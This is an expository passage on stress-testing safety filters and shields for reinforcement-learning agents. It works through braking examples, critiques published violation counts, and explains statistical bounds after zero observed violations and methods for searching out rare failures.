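The barrier function for the vehicle, h = D − v²/8, assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². Suppose they deliver only 3. At 10 m/s, the filter lets the agent hold its speed until 12.5 metres from the wall and then commands full braking. The vehicle reaches the wall at

$$v=\sqrt{10^2-2\cdot 3\cdot 12.5}=5\ \text{m/s}$$

To stop in time, it should have started braking at 16.7 metres.

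The barrier value reveals the error well before the crash. If the true deceleration is a, then

$$\dot h=-v\left(1-\frac{a}{4}\right)$$

If a = 4, h stays at zero during full braking, but if a = 3, it starts falling at 2.5 metres per second as soon as the vehicle brakes. A tenth of a second later, h is −0.25, but the violation count is still zero because the vehicle is 11.5 metres from the wall and won't crash for about another 1.6 seconds.

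This warning comes too late for the vehicle to stop before the wall. It is still useful in a test, where a painted line on an open track can replace the wall. A tester can have the vehicle brake towards the line and read the error from the log.

The warning can come much later if the filter brakes more gently. With k = 1, the filter starts slowing the vehicle at 22.5 metres and the vehicle hits the wall at only about 0.8 m/s, but h stays positive until the vehicle is 30 centimetres from the wall. A difference between the measured change in h and the change the model predicted appears earlier, at about 6.7 metres, when the filter first commands braking of more than 3 m/s² and the vehicle doesn't deliver it. Testers should therefore log this prediction error at every step as well as h.

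A rising intervention rate can be another sign, as it was when Haroon and colleagues made their cart-pole lighter.

### Small errors in the other premises

The guarantee depends on more than the brakes. The table shows what happens to the same vehicle if its brakes deliver the full 4 m/s² but another assumption is slightly wrong. In each case the vehicle approaches at 10 m/s, and the filter does not intervene until h reaches zero.

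| What is wrong | Distance at which braking starts | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 m | 0 m/s |
| The road slopes downhill and cancels 0.5 m/s² of braking | 12.5 m | 3.5 m/s |
| The brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | 10.5 m | 4.0 m/s |
| The distance sensor reads 0.5 m too much | 12.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| The speed sensor reads 5 per cent too low | 11.3 m | 3.1 m/s |
| The filter decides only ten times a second | As late as 11.5 m | Up to 2.8 m/s |

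These errors are all small, but a filter that lets the agent go right up to the boundary leaves no margin for any of them.

The logged barrier value doesn't reveal every error either. If the distance sensor always reads half a metre too much, the filter calculates a barrier value of zero throughout the braking, right up to the collision. To detect this error, the tester has to measure the vehicle's position with a separate instrument.

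Errors that arise between decisions are easy to miss in simulation. If the simulator advances exactly one decision at a time, it never calculates what happens in between. The tester should run many small simulation steps per decision and check the constraint at each one.

### A filter that made things worse

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a predictive filter on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The filter planned with linearised equations, which are accurate only near the point of approximation, while the simulator used the full nonlinear equations. An ordinary controller proposed the actions, and the researchers added random noise to make them more dangerous. They ran 100 episodes at each noise level.

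When the cart had to hold a fixed position, the filter prevented all violations at noise levels up to 5. Without the filter, the controller was in violation at 79 per cent of steps at level 5. But when the cart had to follow a wave whose peaks touched the safety limit, violations at level 5 rose from 23 per cent of steps without the filter to 68 per cent with it. At level 8, the filter's optimisation problem had no solution on either task.

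The noise alone can't explain this failure, because a hard guarantee has to hold for every proposed action, so one of the guarantee's premises must have been false. Yin and colleagues blame the filter's short planning horizon, which they say let the system drift into states from which it could no longer recover. But a valid terminal set is supposed to prevent that, whatever the length of the plan. The linearised model may also have contributed, since noisy proposals probably swing the pole to larger angles, where the approximation is poor.

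Results from a simpler system suggest that the model isn't the only problem. On a double integrator, a point mass whose equations are exactly linear, the same kind of filter had no violations at the three lower noise levels, but its program also became infeasible at the highest. A simulation with a perfect model can help trace the cause of a failure, although it can't test the model. A useful further experiment would be to simulate the cart-pole with the filter's linearised equations. If the violations disappeared, the model would be the cause. If they remained, the tester would have to look at the terminal set, the starting states or the solver.

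Yin and colleagues' filter avoids the linearised model by learning the coefficients of its quadratic program through trial and error. It had no violations at any noise level. They also provide a way to certify such a filter after training, but the certificate assumes linear dynamics, so it doesn't cover the cart-pole. The lack of violations there is an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

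### Barrier filters with learned predictions

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, measured a learned model's error and built it into the filter. A *Koopman* model describes the system with a longer list of numbers than its ordinary state, chosen so that the list changes almost linearly from one step to the next. This keeps the filter's optimisation problem simple even for a nonlinear machine. Kushwaha and Biron fitted the model to 10,000 transitions from random actions. They then calculated how far its predictions of h were off on 2,000 other transitions, and took the 95th percentile of that error as a margin ρ. The filter requires

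$$h_{\text{predicted}}(t+1)\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(t)+\rho$$

with η = 0.9. If the true error never exceeds ρ and the program never needs slack, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

The experiments used the learning algorithm SAC to train agents on four simulated systems, with three runs per method. The budget-constrained agent in the table used SAC with an adaptive penalty on total cost. The numbers for the cart-pole and the quadrotor come from their tracking tasks.

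| System | Margin ρ | Violating steps with the filter | Plain SAC | Budget-constrained SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.0009 | 0% | 35% | 33% |
| Quadrotor | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37% | 78% | 3.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 83% | 98% | 98% |

The filter did worse as its prediction error grew, so Kushwaha and Biron recommend that designers check ρ before training. The two-legged Walker and the running HalfCheetah have speed limits, and the learned model doesn't capture the jolts when their feet hit the ground. On Walker, the budget-constrained agent had far fewer violations than the filtered one and a slightly higher return.

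A large ρ can make the filter's requirement impossible to meet. When Walker is at its speed limit, h is zero, and the filter requires the predicted speed to be about 0.7 m/s lower at the next step. If the motors can't slow the robot that quickly, the program uses slack and the guarantee no longer holds. Kushwaha and Biron report frequent use of slack on both running robots.

They also argue that the filter switches itself off when the robot is far above the limit, because the right-hand side of the condition is then negative and any action satisfies it. The arithmetic doesn't support this. At Walker's lowest reported h of −7.8, the filter would require a predicted h of at least −0.08 at the next step, an almost complete recovery in one step. Slack is the more plausible explanation here too.

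#### Doubts about the counts

The zero-violation result on the cart-pole is less convincing than it looks. In the other cart-pole task, holding a position, the filtered agent and plain SAC had almost the same return (88.6 and 88.5) and the same cost of 9.6. Yet the paper reports violations at 0 per cent of steps for the filtered agent and 23 per cent for plain SAC. The stated limit is 0.2 metres either side of the centre, so the distance to the nearer limit is at most 0.2, but the reported minimum of h is 1.94. Perhaps the filter and its violation count used a much wider limit than the environment's cost did.

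The counts for the running robots don't match either. For every agent without a filter, the cost per episode equals the violation rate times 1,000. The filtered agent on HalfCheetah has a violation rate of 83 per cent, but its cost is 191 rather than 830. Shorter episodes or a different counting rule could explain the gap. Judged by cost, the filter removed about four fifths of HalfCheetah's violations. On Walker, the filtered agent had twice the cost of the budget-constrained agent but eleven times its violation rate. Counting every agent's violations with the same program, separate from the methods themselves, would have settled the question.

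The evidence for ρ as a predictor is also weaker than the table makes it look. It covers only four systems, and the two with large errors are also the two with many joints and hard ground contact. ρ also has the same units as h, which are metres for the cart and metres per second for the runners, so it would be better to compare ρ with the room available. For the cart, ρ is 0.0009 metres, which is less than half a per cent of the distance from the centre to the limit.

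Even a well-measured ρ doesn't justify promising zero violations. When ρ is the 95th percentile of the held-out errors, about 5 per cent of them exceed it, which would be 50 steps in an episode of 1,000. The errors may also be larger in use, because they were measured under random actions and a trained agent visits other states. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge this and advise designers to keep comparing the real error with ρ during training.

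Learned barriers, such as the value filter in Oh and colleagues' experiment, have the same weakness as learned dynamics.

### Shields that estimate their probabilities

If the transition probabilities a shield needs are unknown, the designer can estimate them from data. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, tried this on 24 slippery grid worlds, repeating each experiment 30 times. They learned the whole model from the agent's exploration and rebuilt the shield every 1,000 episodes.

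For two of the three types of world, the shielded agents did better on average than the unshielded ones in the larger worlds. The shield made hardly any difference in the smallest worlds or in any world of the third type. In the largest world of one type, the number of violations varied widely between shielded runs until the end of training, and Tappler and colleagues suspect that some models lacked information relevant to safety. In the models used during training, an untried action also leaves the state unchanged. This lets the agent explore, but the shield then has no basis for blocking a dangerous action that the agent has never tried.

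#### Robust shields

Later work replaces the single estimate with a range. Suppose the agent has tried an action ten times and never slipped. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the slip probability is the observed frequency, zero. But if the true probability is 10 per cent, ten tries without a slip happen 35 per cent of the time. If the agent never slips, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 31 per cent after ten tries, from 0 to 3.6 per cent after a hundred, and from 0 to 0.4 per cent after a thousand.

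Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability p of ever violating the specification. The shield starts with p as its allowance and keeps track of how much remains. In simplified form, it permits action a in state s only if

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ y$$

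Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities consistent with the data, y is the remaining allowance, and v(s′) is the allowance the agent would have in the next state, which must be large enough to leave it some safe way to continue. Because the shield carries the remaining allowance forward instead of granting a new one at every step, the total probability of a violation stays at or below p. This holds with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all the intervals contain the true values.

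The experiments compared four shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. One shield used the true probabilities and another used maximum-likelihood estimates. The other two used probability intervals, but only one was given the possible transitions in advance. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and did three training runs per setting.

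The maximum-likelihood shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even though its agents often earned high rewards. Both interval shields met the requirement wherever they could be built. Their agents earned less when samples were few, but as the samples increased, their rewards approached those earned under the shield with the true model. In the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 test episodes, so the safety figures are coarse, and the proof is stronger evidence for the interval shields than the measurements are.

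These samples came from a simulator where the researchers could try every action in every state. On a real machine, some of those trials would be dangerous.

#### Shields that adapt while the agent learns

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address that problem by estimating the transition probabilities from the agent's ordinary training. Their method starts with a list of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It normally recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. They tested 21 configurations with 100 repetitions each on five small simulated tasks, and included an *oracle* shield that had the true probabilities.

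In most tasks, the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as the oracle. In one task, the agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield, 4.5 per cent with the oracle and about 4 per cent with the standard adaptive shield. But the agent with the adaptive shield earned less than half the reward of the agent with the oracle (8.3 against 19.9).

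The oracle's 4.5 per cent violation rate can't come from a wrong model, but it could come from the new 5 per cent risk this shield allows at each decision. Without the oracle, a reader might have blamed the adaptive shield's violations on errors in its estimates.

The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked:

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes, crossroads task | Unsafe episodes, gravity task | Reward, gravity task |
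|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In the crossroads task, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead didn't keep the agent off the risky road, and better probability estimates would not have fixed this.

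Brorholt and colleagues also found that cautious estimates don't always make an agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, the robust shield treated little-explored states as dangerous and kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, although there may have been a safer one. A shield that used the best case within each interval let the agent explore more. Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help either. The final aircraft policy was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, and in 7.0 per cent when it was updated every 2,000.

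Such caution can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model, so the method lets the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, which it does at 5 per cent of steps. The shield therefore does not guarantee zero violations during training. One strength of the study is that the researchers calculated the final policies' safety exactly from the true model instead of counting violations in a sample of episodes.

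### What a wider safety margin costs

Defenders of filters can reply that a good designer never relies on a single estimate. If the braking deceleration could be anywhere from 3 to 4 m/s², the filter should assume 3. The guarantee then covers the whole range, and the crash in the braking example doesn't happen.

This is the right remedy, but it makes the filter less permissive. The table shows the effect for a vehicle whose brakes actually deliver 4 m/s². The last column covers distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s.

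| Braking the filter assumes | Braking starts at (from 10 m/s) | Time to stop when starting 25 m away | Share of truly safe states allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 3.75 s | 100% |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 4.2 s | 87% |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 5.0 s | 71% |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | Start not allowed | 50% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' results suggest that more data can reduce this drawback. A wider margin isn't always available, though. In Kushwaha and Biron's results on running robots, the filter often couldn't meet the condition with the robots' motors.

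A wider bound is still an assumption. A filter that assumes braking of at least 3 m/s² has no guarantee on ice. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. If a system's own motion is completely unknown and the controller sees only the present state, no policy can guarantee zero violations, even when the effect of the controls is known. The system might already be at the edge of the safe set, and its unknown motion might carry it outwards faster than the chosen action pushes it back.

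A very short record of recent states and actions changes this result, because the controller can use it to measure how the state is moving and correct it. Ray and colleagues give a method that guarantees zero violations from such a record. The method requires knowledge of the directions in which the controls push the state, and roughly how strongly they push. The controls must also act directly on every state variable, which rules out the vehicle because its brakes directly change its speed but not its distance. A designer can therefore reduce what the filter assumes, but a tester will always have some assumption left to check.

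### A stress test for filters

A stress test changes the simulated system while the filter keeps its old model. It can follow these steps.

1. List the premises with their stated bounds, such as braking of at least 4 m/s², a delay of zero, or a slip probability of at most 10 per cent.
2. Freeze the policy and the filter. If the filter normally adapts, test the adapting version separately.
3. Choose starting states from which a perfect controller could still avoid a violation at the largest error in the test. A start 14 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, for example, would suit brakes of 4 m/s² but not of 3.
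4. Run the test with no error. Violations here point to the code, the solver or the risk that the filter is designed to allow.
5. Increase one error in small steps up to its stated bound and then well past it. Any violation within the bound refutes a hard guarantee. Violations beyond it don't, but they show how quickly protection is lost.
6. Repeat every run with the budget-constrained agent, with the filtered agent's policy alone, and with a more cautious version of the filter.
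7. Record the severity of each violation, the lowest h, the prediction error, the slack and the intervention rate. Note how long before the violation the first warning appeared.
8. Plot violations against the size of the error, with one curve for each agent.
9. Combine the errors that are likely to occur together.

To see why the whole curve matters, suppose three agents approach the wall at 10 m/s. Two have filters, one assuming braking of 4 m/s² and the other 3 m/s², and hold their speed until the filter brakes. The third is a budget-constrained agent that brakes fully at a distance drawn uniformly from 12 to 20 metres. The table gives the share of episodes with a crash.

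| True braking | Filter assuming 4 m/s² | Filter assuming 3 m/s² | Budget-constrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m/s² | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 3.9 m/s² | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 3.5 m/s² | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| 3.0 m/s² | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| 2.5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a test with perfect brakes, both filters would rank above the budget-constrained agent. If the brakes lose 2.5 per cent of their force, the filter without a margin becomes the worst of the three by this measure. Impact speed gives a fuller picture, because that filter's vehicle hits the wall at only 1.6 m/s when braking is 3.9 m/s², compared with 5 m/s when braking is 3 m/s².

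The last step of the procedure is necessary because a margin can cover either of two errors alone but not both together. The filter that assumes 3 m/s² starts braking 16.7 metres from the wall. It prevents a crash if the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², or if good brakes respond 0.2 seconds late. If the brakes are both weak and late, the vehicle hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

All the experiments described above with learned models and estimated probabilities ran in simulation, where researchers can set the size of an error exactly. On a physical machine, a tester can add weight, tilt the track or delay the commands, and use an imaginary wall instead of a real one. The tester also has to measure how large these errors get in ordinary use. A filter that tolerates losing a quarter of the braking force has ample margin if the brakes never lose more than a tenth, but not if a wet road halves the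 force.

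## What zero observed violations proves statistically

A single violation can refute a guarantee, but a test with no violations is harder to interpret. Researchers who report zero violations may have proved from certain premises that none will occur, as in the induction proof for safety filters, or they may have run a test and counted none. The proof covers every future episode in which its premises hold, but the count covers only the episodes tested, so drawing conclusions from it about the next episode requires statistics.

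Papers on filters often report both a safety proof and a count of zero violations. Experiments can check the code and whether the proof's premises hold in the simulator. Krasowski and colleagues write that their experiments confirm the theory that provably safe methods are safe when the theory's premises hold, but a theorem doesn't need experimental confirmation, and no number of episodes without violations could prove one.

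How much a clean test adds depends on how often the suspected fault would cause a violation. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the premises is false. If a false premise would cause violations in 5 per cent of episodes, 30 clean episodes reduce her doubt from 10 to about 2 per cent. If it would cause a violation in only one episode in a thousand, the same test reduces her doubt to 9.7 per cent. Testing finds gross errors quickly, but it gives little evidence about faults that rarely cause violations and none about conditions that never occur in the test.

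### The upper bound after a clean test

Let p be the probability that an episode contains at least one violation. If the episodes are independent and p is the same for each, the probability of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10 per cent, for example, a test of 15 episodes will show no violations about 21 per cent of the time, so seeing none in 15 episodes can't rule out a rate of 10 per cent.

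The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean episodes | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
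|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one episode in 10,000 has one. A single violation would raise the upper bound on the violation rate, and the tester would need more episodes to bring it back down.

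The bound is the highest violation rate that the test hasn't ruled out at this confidence level. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact formula and use it to plan a trial of a treatment that might reduce hearing loss caused by a cancer drug. The drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients receive the additional treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

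*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Similar questions apply to tests of a safety filter. For example, a ten-second episode may end before a slowly drifting system reaches the safety limit.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients grouped by age and sex. If a vehicle completes 100 episodes without a violation but only five were on a wet road, the upper bound on its violation rate on wet roads is 45 per cent.

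### Test sizes in published work

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues evaluated the safety of their robust shields over 15 episodes per evaluation. If all 15 pass without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 18.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The shields are designed to guarantee a violation probability below a chosen threshold rather than zero, but 15 episodes are too few to confirm a strict threshold. An agent that violates the specification in 5 per cent of episodes has a 46 per cent chance of completing all 15 without a violation. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent, at the same confidence level, takes at least 29 episodes without a violation.

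Krasowski and colleagues tested each trained variant for 30 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the violation rate of a variant with no observed violations. On the pendulum, eleven filtered variants of continuous PPO had no violations, and pooling their 330 episodes gives a bound of 0.9 per cent on their average rate. Pooling is reasonable here because all these agents used the same safe set, and the proof is supposed to hold for any action the agent proposes.

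Kushwaha and Biron ran ten episodes for each of three training runs. On a cart-pole task, none of the 30 episodes had a violation, which again gives an upper bound of 9.5 per cent, but only on the violation rate averaged over the three policies. For each policy separately, the bound from ten episodes is 26 per cent.

Their table gives the violation rate as 0.000 ± 0.000. The second number is a standard deviation, which is zero for any list of zeros, however many entries it has, so it doesn't show how precise the estimate is. The upper bound on the violation rate would be more useful in that column.

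#### Zero counts inside the filter

A shield that learns its model from data has the same problem with transitions it has never seen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that even a large sample can't prove that a transition is impossible. When they don't know the possible transitions in advance, they assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the chance of not seeing a given possible transition in 299 tries is less than 5 per cent.

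A count of zero violations is evidence of their absence only if the extra assumption is true, so a tester has to ask whether it is. The assumption is easy to justify for a board game with dice, but not for a vehicle whose brakes might fail once in a million stops.

### Episodes and training runs

Thousands of episodes with one trained policy provide good evidence about that policy but very little about the method that produced it. Suppose one training run in three yields an unsafe policy and the others yield policies that never violate the safety constraints. A researcher who trains once has a two in three chance of getting a safe policy. She can then run 10,000 episodes without a violation and correctly report an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on that policy's violation rate per episode. Someone else who trains with the same code still has a one in three chance of getting an unsafe policy.

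To test the training method, researchers have to count runs instead of episodes. The formula is the same, with n as the number of independent runs and p as the share of runs that yield a violating policy:

| Clean training runs | Upper bound on the share of runs that yield a violating policy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If half of all runs produced a violating policy, three runs would still all be clean one time in eight. Even the bounds in the table assume that the tester detects every violating policy, which ten episodes per policy can't ensure.

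Training runs can differ a lot. On the walking robot Walker, Kushwaha and Biron's filtered agents were in violation at 37 per cent of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five simulated driving agents that had no safety filter. The worst crashed about once in 200 episodes and the best about once in 2,700.

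For filtered agents, new random seeds may not test every source of variation. If ten agents train behind one filter, the ten runs test that filter against ten policies, but not whether the procedure for building the filter would work a second time. If the filter's model comes from data, researchers need to collect new data and rebuild the filter for each run to test that procedure.

The evidence needed depends on what people will use. A company that installs one frozen policy and filter on its machines needs to test that combination, while an engineer who plans to retrain the method on another robot needs evidence from many training runs.

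#### Episodes that aren't independent

If the policy, simulator and starting state are all fixed and nothing is random, every episode is identical, so episodes after the first add no evidence, even about that one policy.

Choosing a policy because its test showed no violations also invalidates the bound. Suppose a researcher saves 20 versions of an agent, each of which violates the constraint in 10 per cent of episodes, and tests each on 15 episodes. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one version will pass without a violation. If she publishes that version with a bound of 18.1 per cent, the bound happens to be true, but the method that produced it is unreliable. Testing the chosen version on new episodes would give a valid bound. Kushwaha and Biron avoided this problem by reporting the final version of each agent instead of the best one.

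### Rates per step

A violation rate looks much lower when authors divide by steps instead of episodes. If each step has a probability q of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in an episode of T steps is

$$1-(1-q)^T\ \approx\ Tq$$

If violations occur once per 100,000 steps and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, about 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation. A table that rounds to three decimals would show this per-step rate as 0.000. It would also show 0.000 for a rate just under one in 2,000 steps, at which nearly 40 per cent of episodes would contain a violation.

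The same happens with upper bounds. Thirty clean episodes of 1,000 steps are 30,000 clean steps, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.01 per cent per step. The formula converts this to 9.5 per cent per episode, which sounds far worse but rests on the same evidence.

Steps in one episode are rarely independent, because a vehicle that is touching the wall will probably still be touching it a tenth of a second later. If violations come in runs of 100 steps, a rate of one in 100,000 steps means a violation in only one episode in 10,000. The share of episodes with a violation is therefore at most Tq. Counting whole episodes is a safer way to bound that share from a test with no violations.

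Long episodes also make it hard to guarantee safety with a learned model. Kushwaha and Biron calculate what their filter would need to keep its prediction errors within the margin for a whole episode of 1,000 steps, with two barriers and 98 per cent confidence. Each check may then fail with a probability of at most

$$\frac{0.02}{1000\times 2}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

A test on 2,000 held-out transitions can't establish a failure probability below about one in 2,000 per check. Over an episode of 2,000 checks, that adds up to a limit of about 100 per cent, so the test guarantees nothing about a whole episode. A useful guarantee would take about 100,000 held-out transitions.

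### Searching for failures

Waiting for a rare violation by chance can take too long. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. They note that the company would need to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its cars are safe enough. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million miles without a crash, and any change to the software may mean restarting the test.

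#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of starting state x in use and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

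Suppose one trip in 1,000 starts on ice, and the vehicle crashes on 10 per cent of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary test trips have a 90 per cent chance of producing no crash. If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 trips on ice, about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

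A targeted test is less useful when it finds no crashes. If none of the 1,000 trips ends in a crash, the tester has only 500 clean trips on ordinary roads, and the upper bound on the crash rate for all driving is about 0.6 per cent. A random test of the same length would have given 0.3 per cent. The targeted test gives a much lower bound only if the tester already knows that all crashes happen on ice.

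The tester also has to know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures from the starting state. Their agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained it on data from earlier versions, which had failed more often during training. They then drew many starting states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

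The search was tested on five agents that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes with random starts, but the search needed a median of only 33 episodes to find a fall. A tester who ran 1,000 random episodes with the median agent would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

These results are from 2018, and the speed-up may differ for other agents. Later work extended the approach from starting states to whole sequences of events. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) treats the test as a decision problem for an adversary, with the tested policy as a fixed part of the adversary's environment.

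Earlier versions of an agent trained behind a working filter have no failures for the network to learn from. A tester could create some by weakening the filter, for example by making it assume the brakes are stronger than they are, then train the network on those failures and use it to test the original filter.

#### Adaptive stress testing

A search over sequences can find failures that nobody needs to worry about, such as a collision with a car that swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the *most likely* sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

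$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{a failure by the end}$$

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, and p is its probability in state sₜ. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the disturbances using only a simulator, with no knowledge of the tested system's internals. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

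A variant of the method searches for cases where one system fails and another doesn't. This could help compare two filters, or a filtered agent with a budget-constrained one, because it would concentrate on the situations where they differ.

The search can miss failures, though. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep rediscovering the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

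For a hard filter, the search for violations can include the agent's actions as well as the disturbances. The guarantee is supposed to hold for any policy, so a tester can train one solely to cause a violation. If that policy succeeds while all disturbances stay within their stated bounds, the guarantee is false, however unlikely an ordinary agent is to act that way.

#### When the search finds nothing

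A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Lee and colleagues contrast search methods with formal verification, which can prove that a model contains no violations but often has to simplify the system. The tester also can't put the number of attempts that found no failure into the formula for the upper bound, because the formula requires episodes drawn at random from the conditions of use and the search picks its episodes deliberately.

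The value of a failed search depends on how reliably the search finds failures when they exist. Testers can measure this by planting faults. In the braking example, they could make the filter assume brakes slightly stronger than the real ones, or delay its commands by a tenth of a second, and record how often the search finds a collision. If it finds nearly all the planted faults but nothing in the original filter, faults of those kinds are probably absent. If it misses half of them, finding nothing in the original filter is much weaker evidence. Neither result provides much evidence about kinds of faults the testers didn't think to plant.
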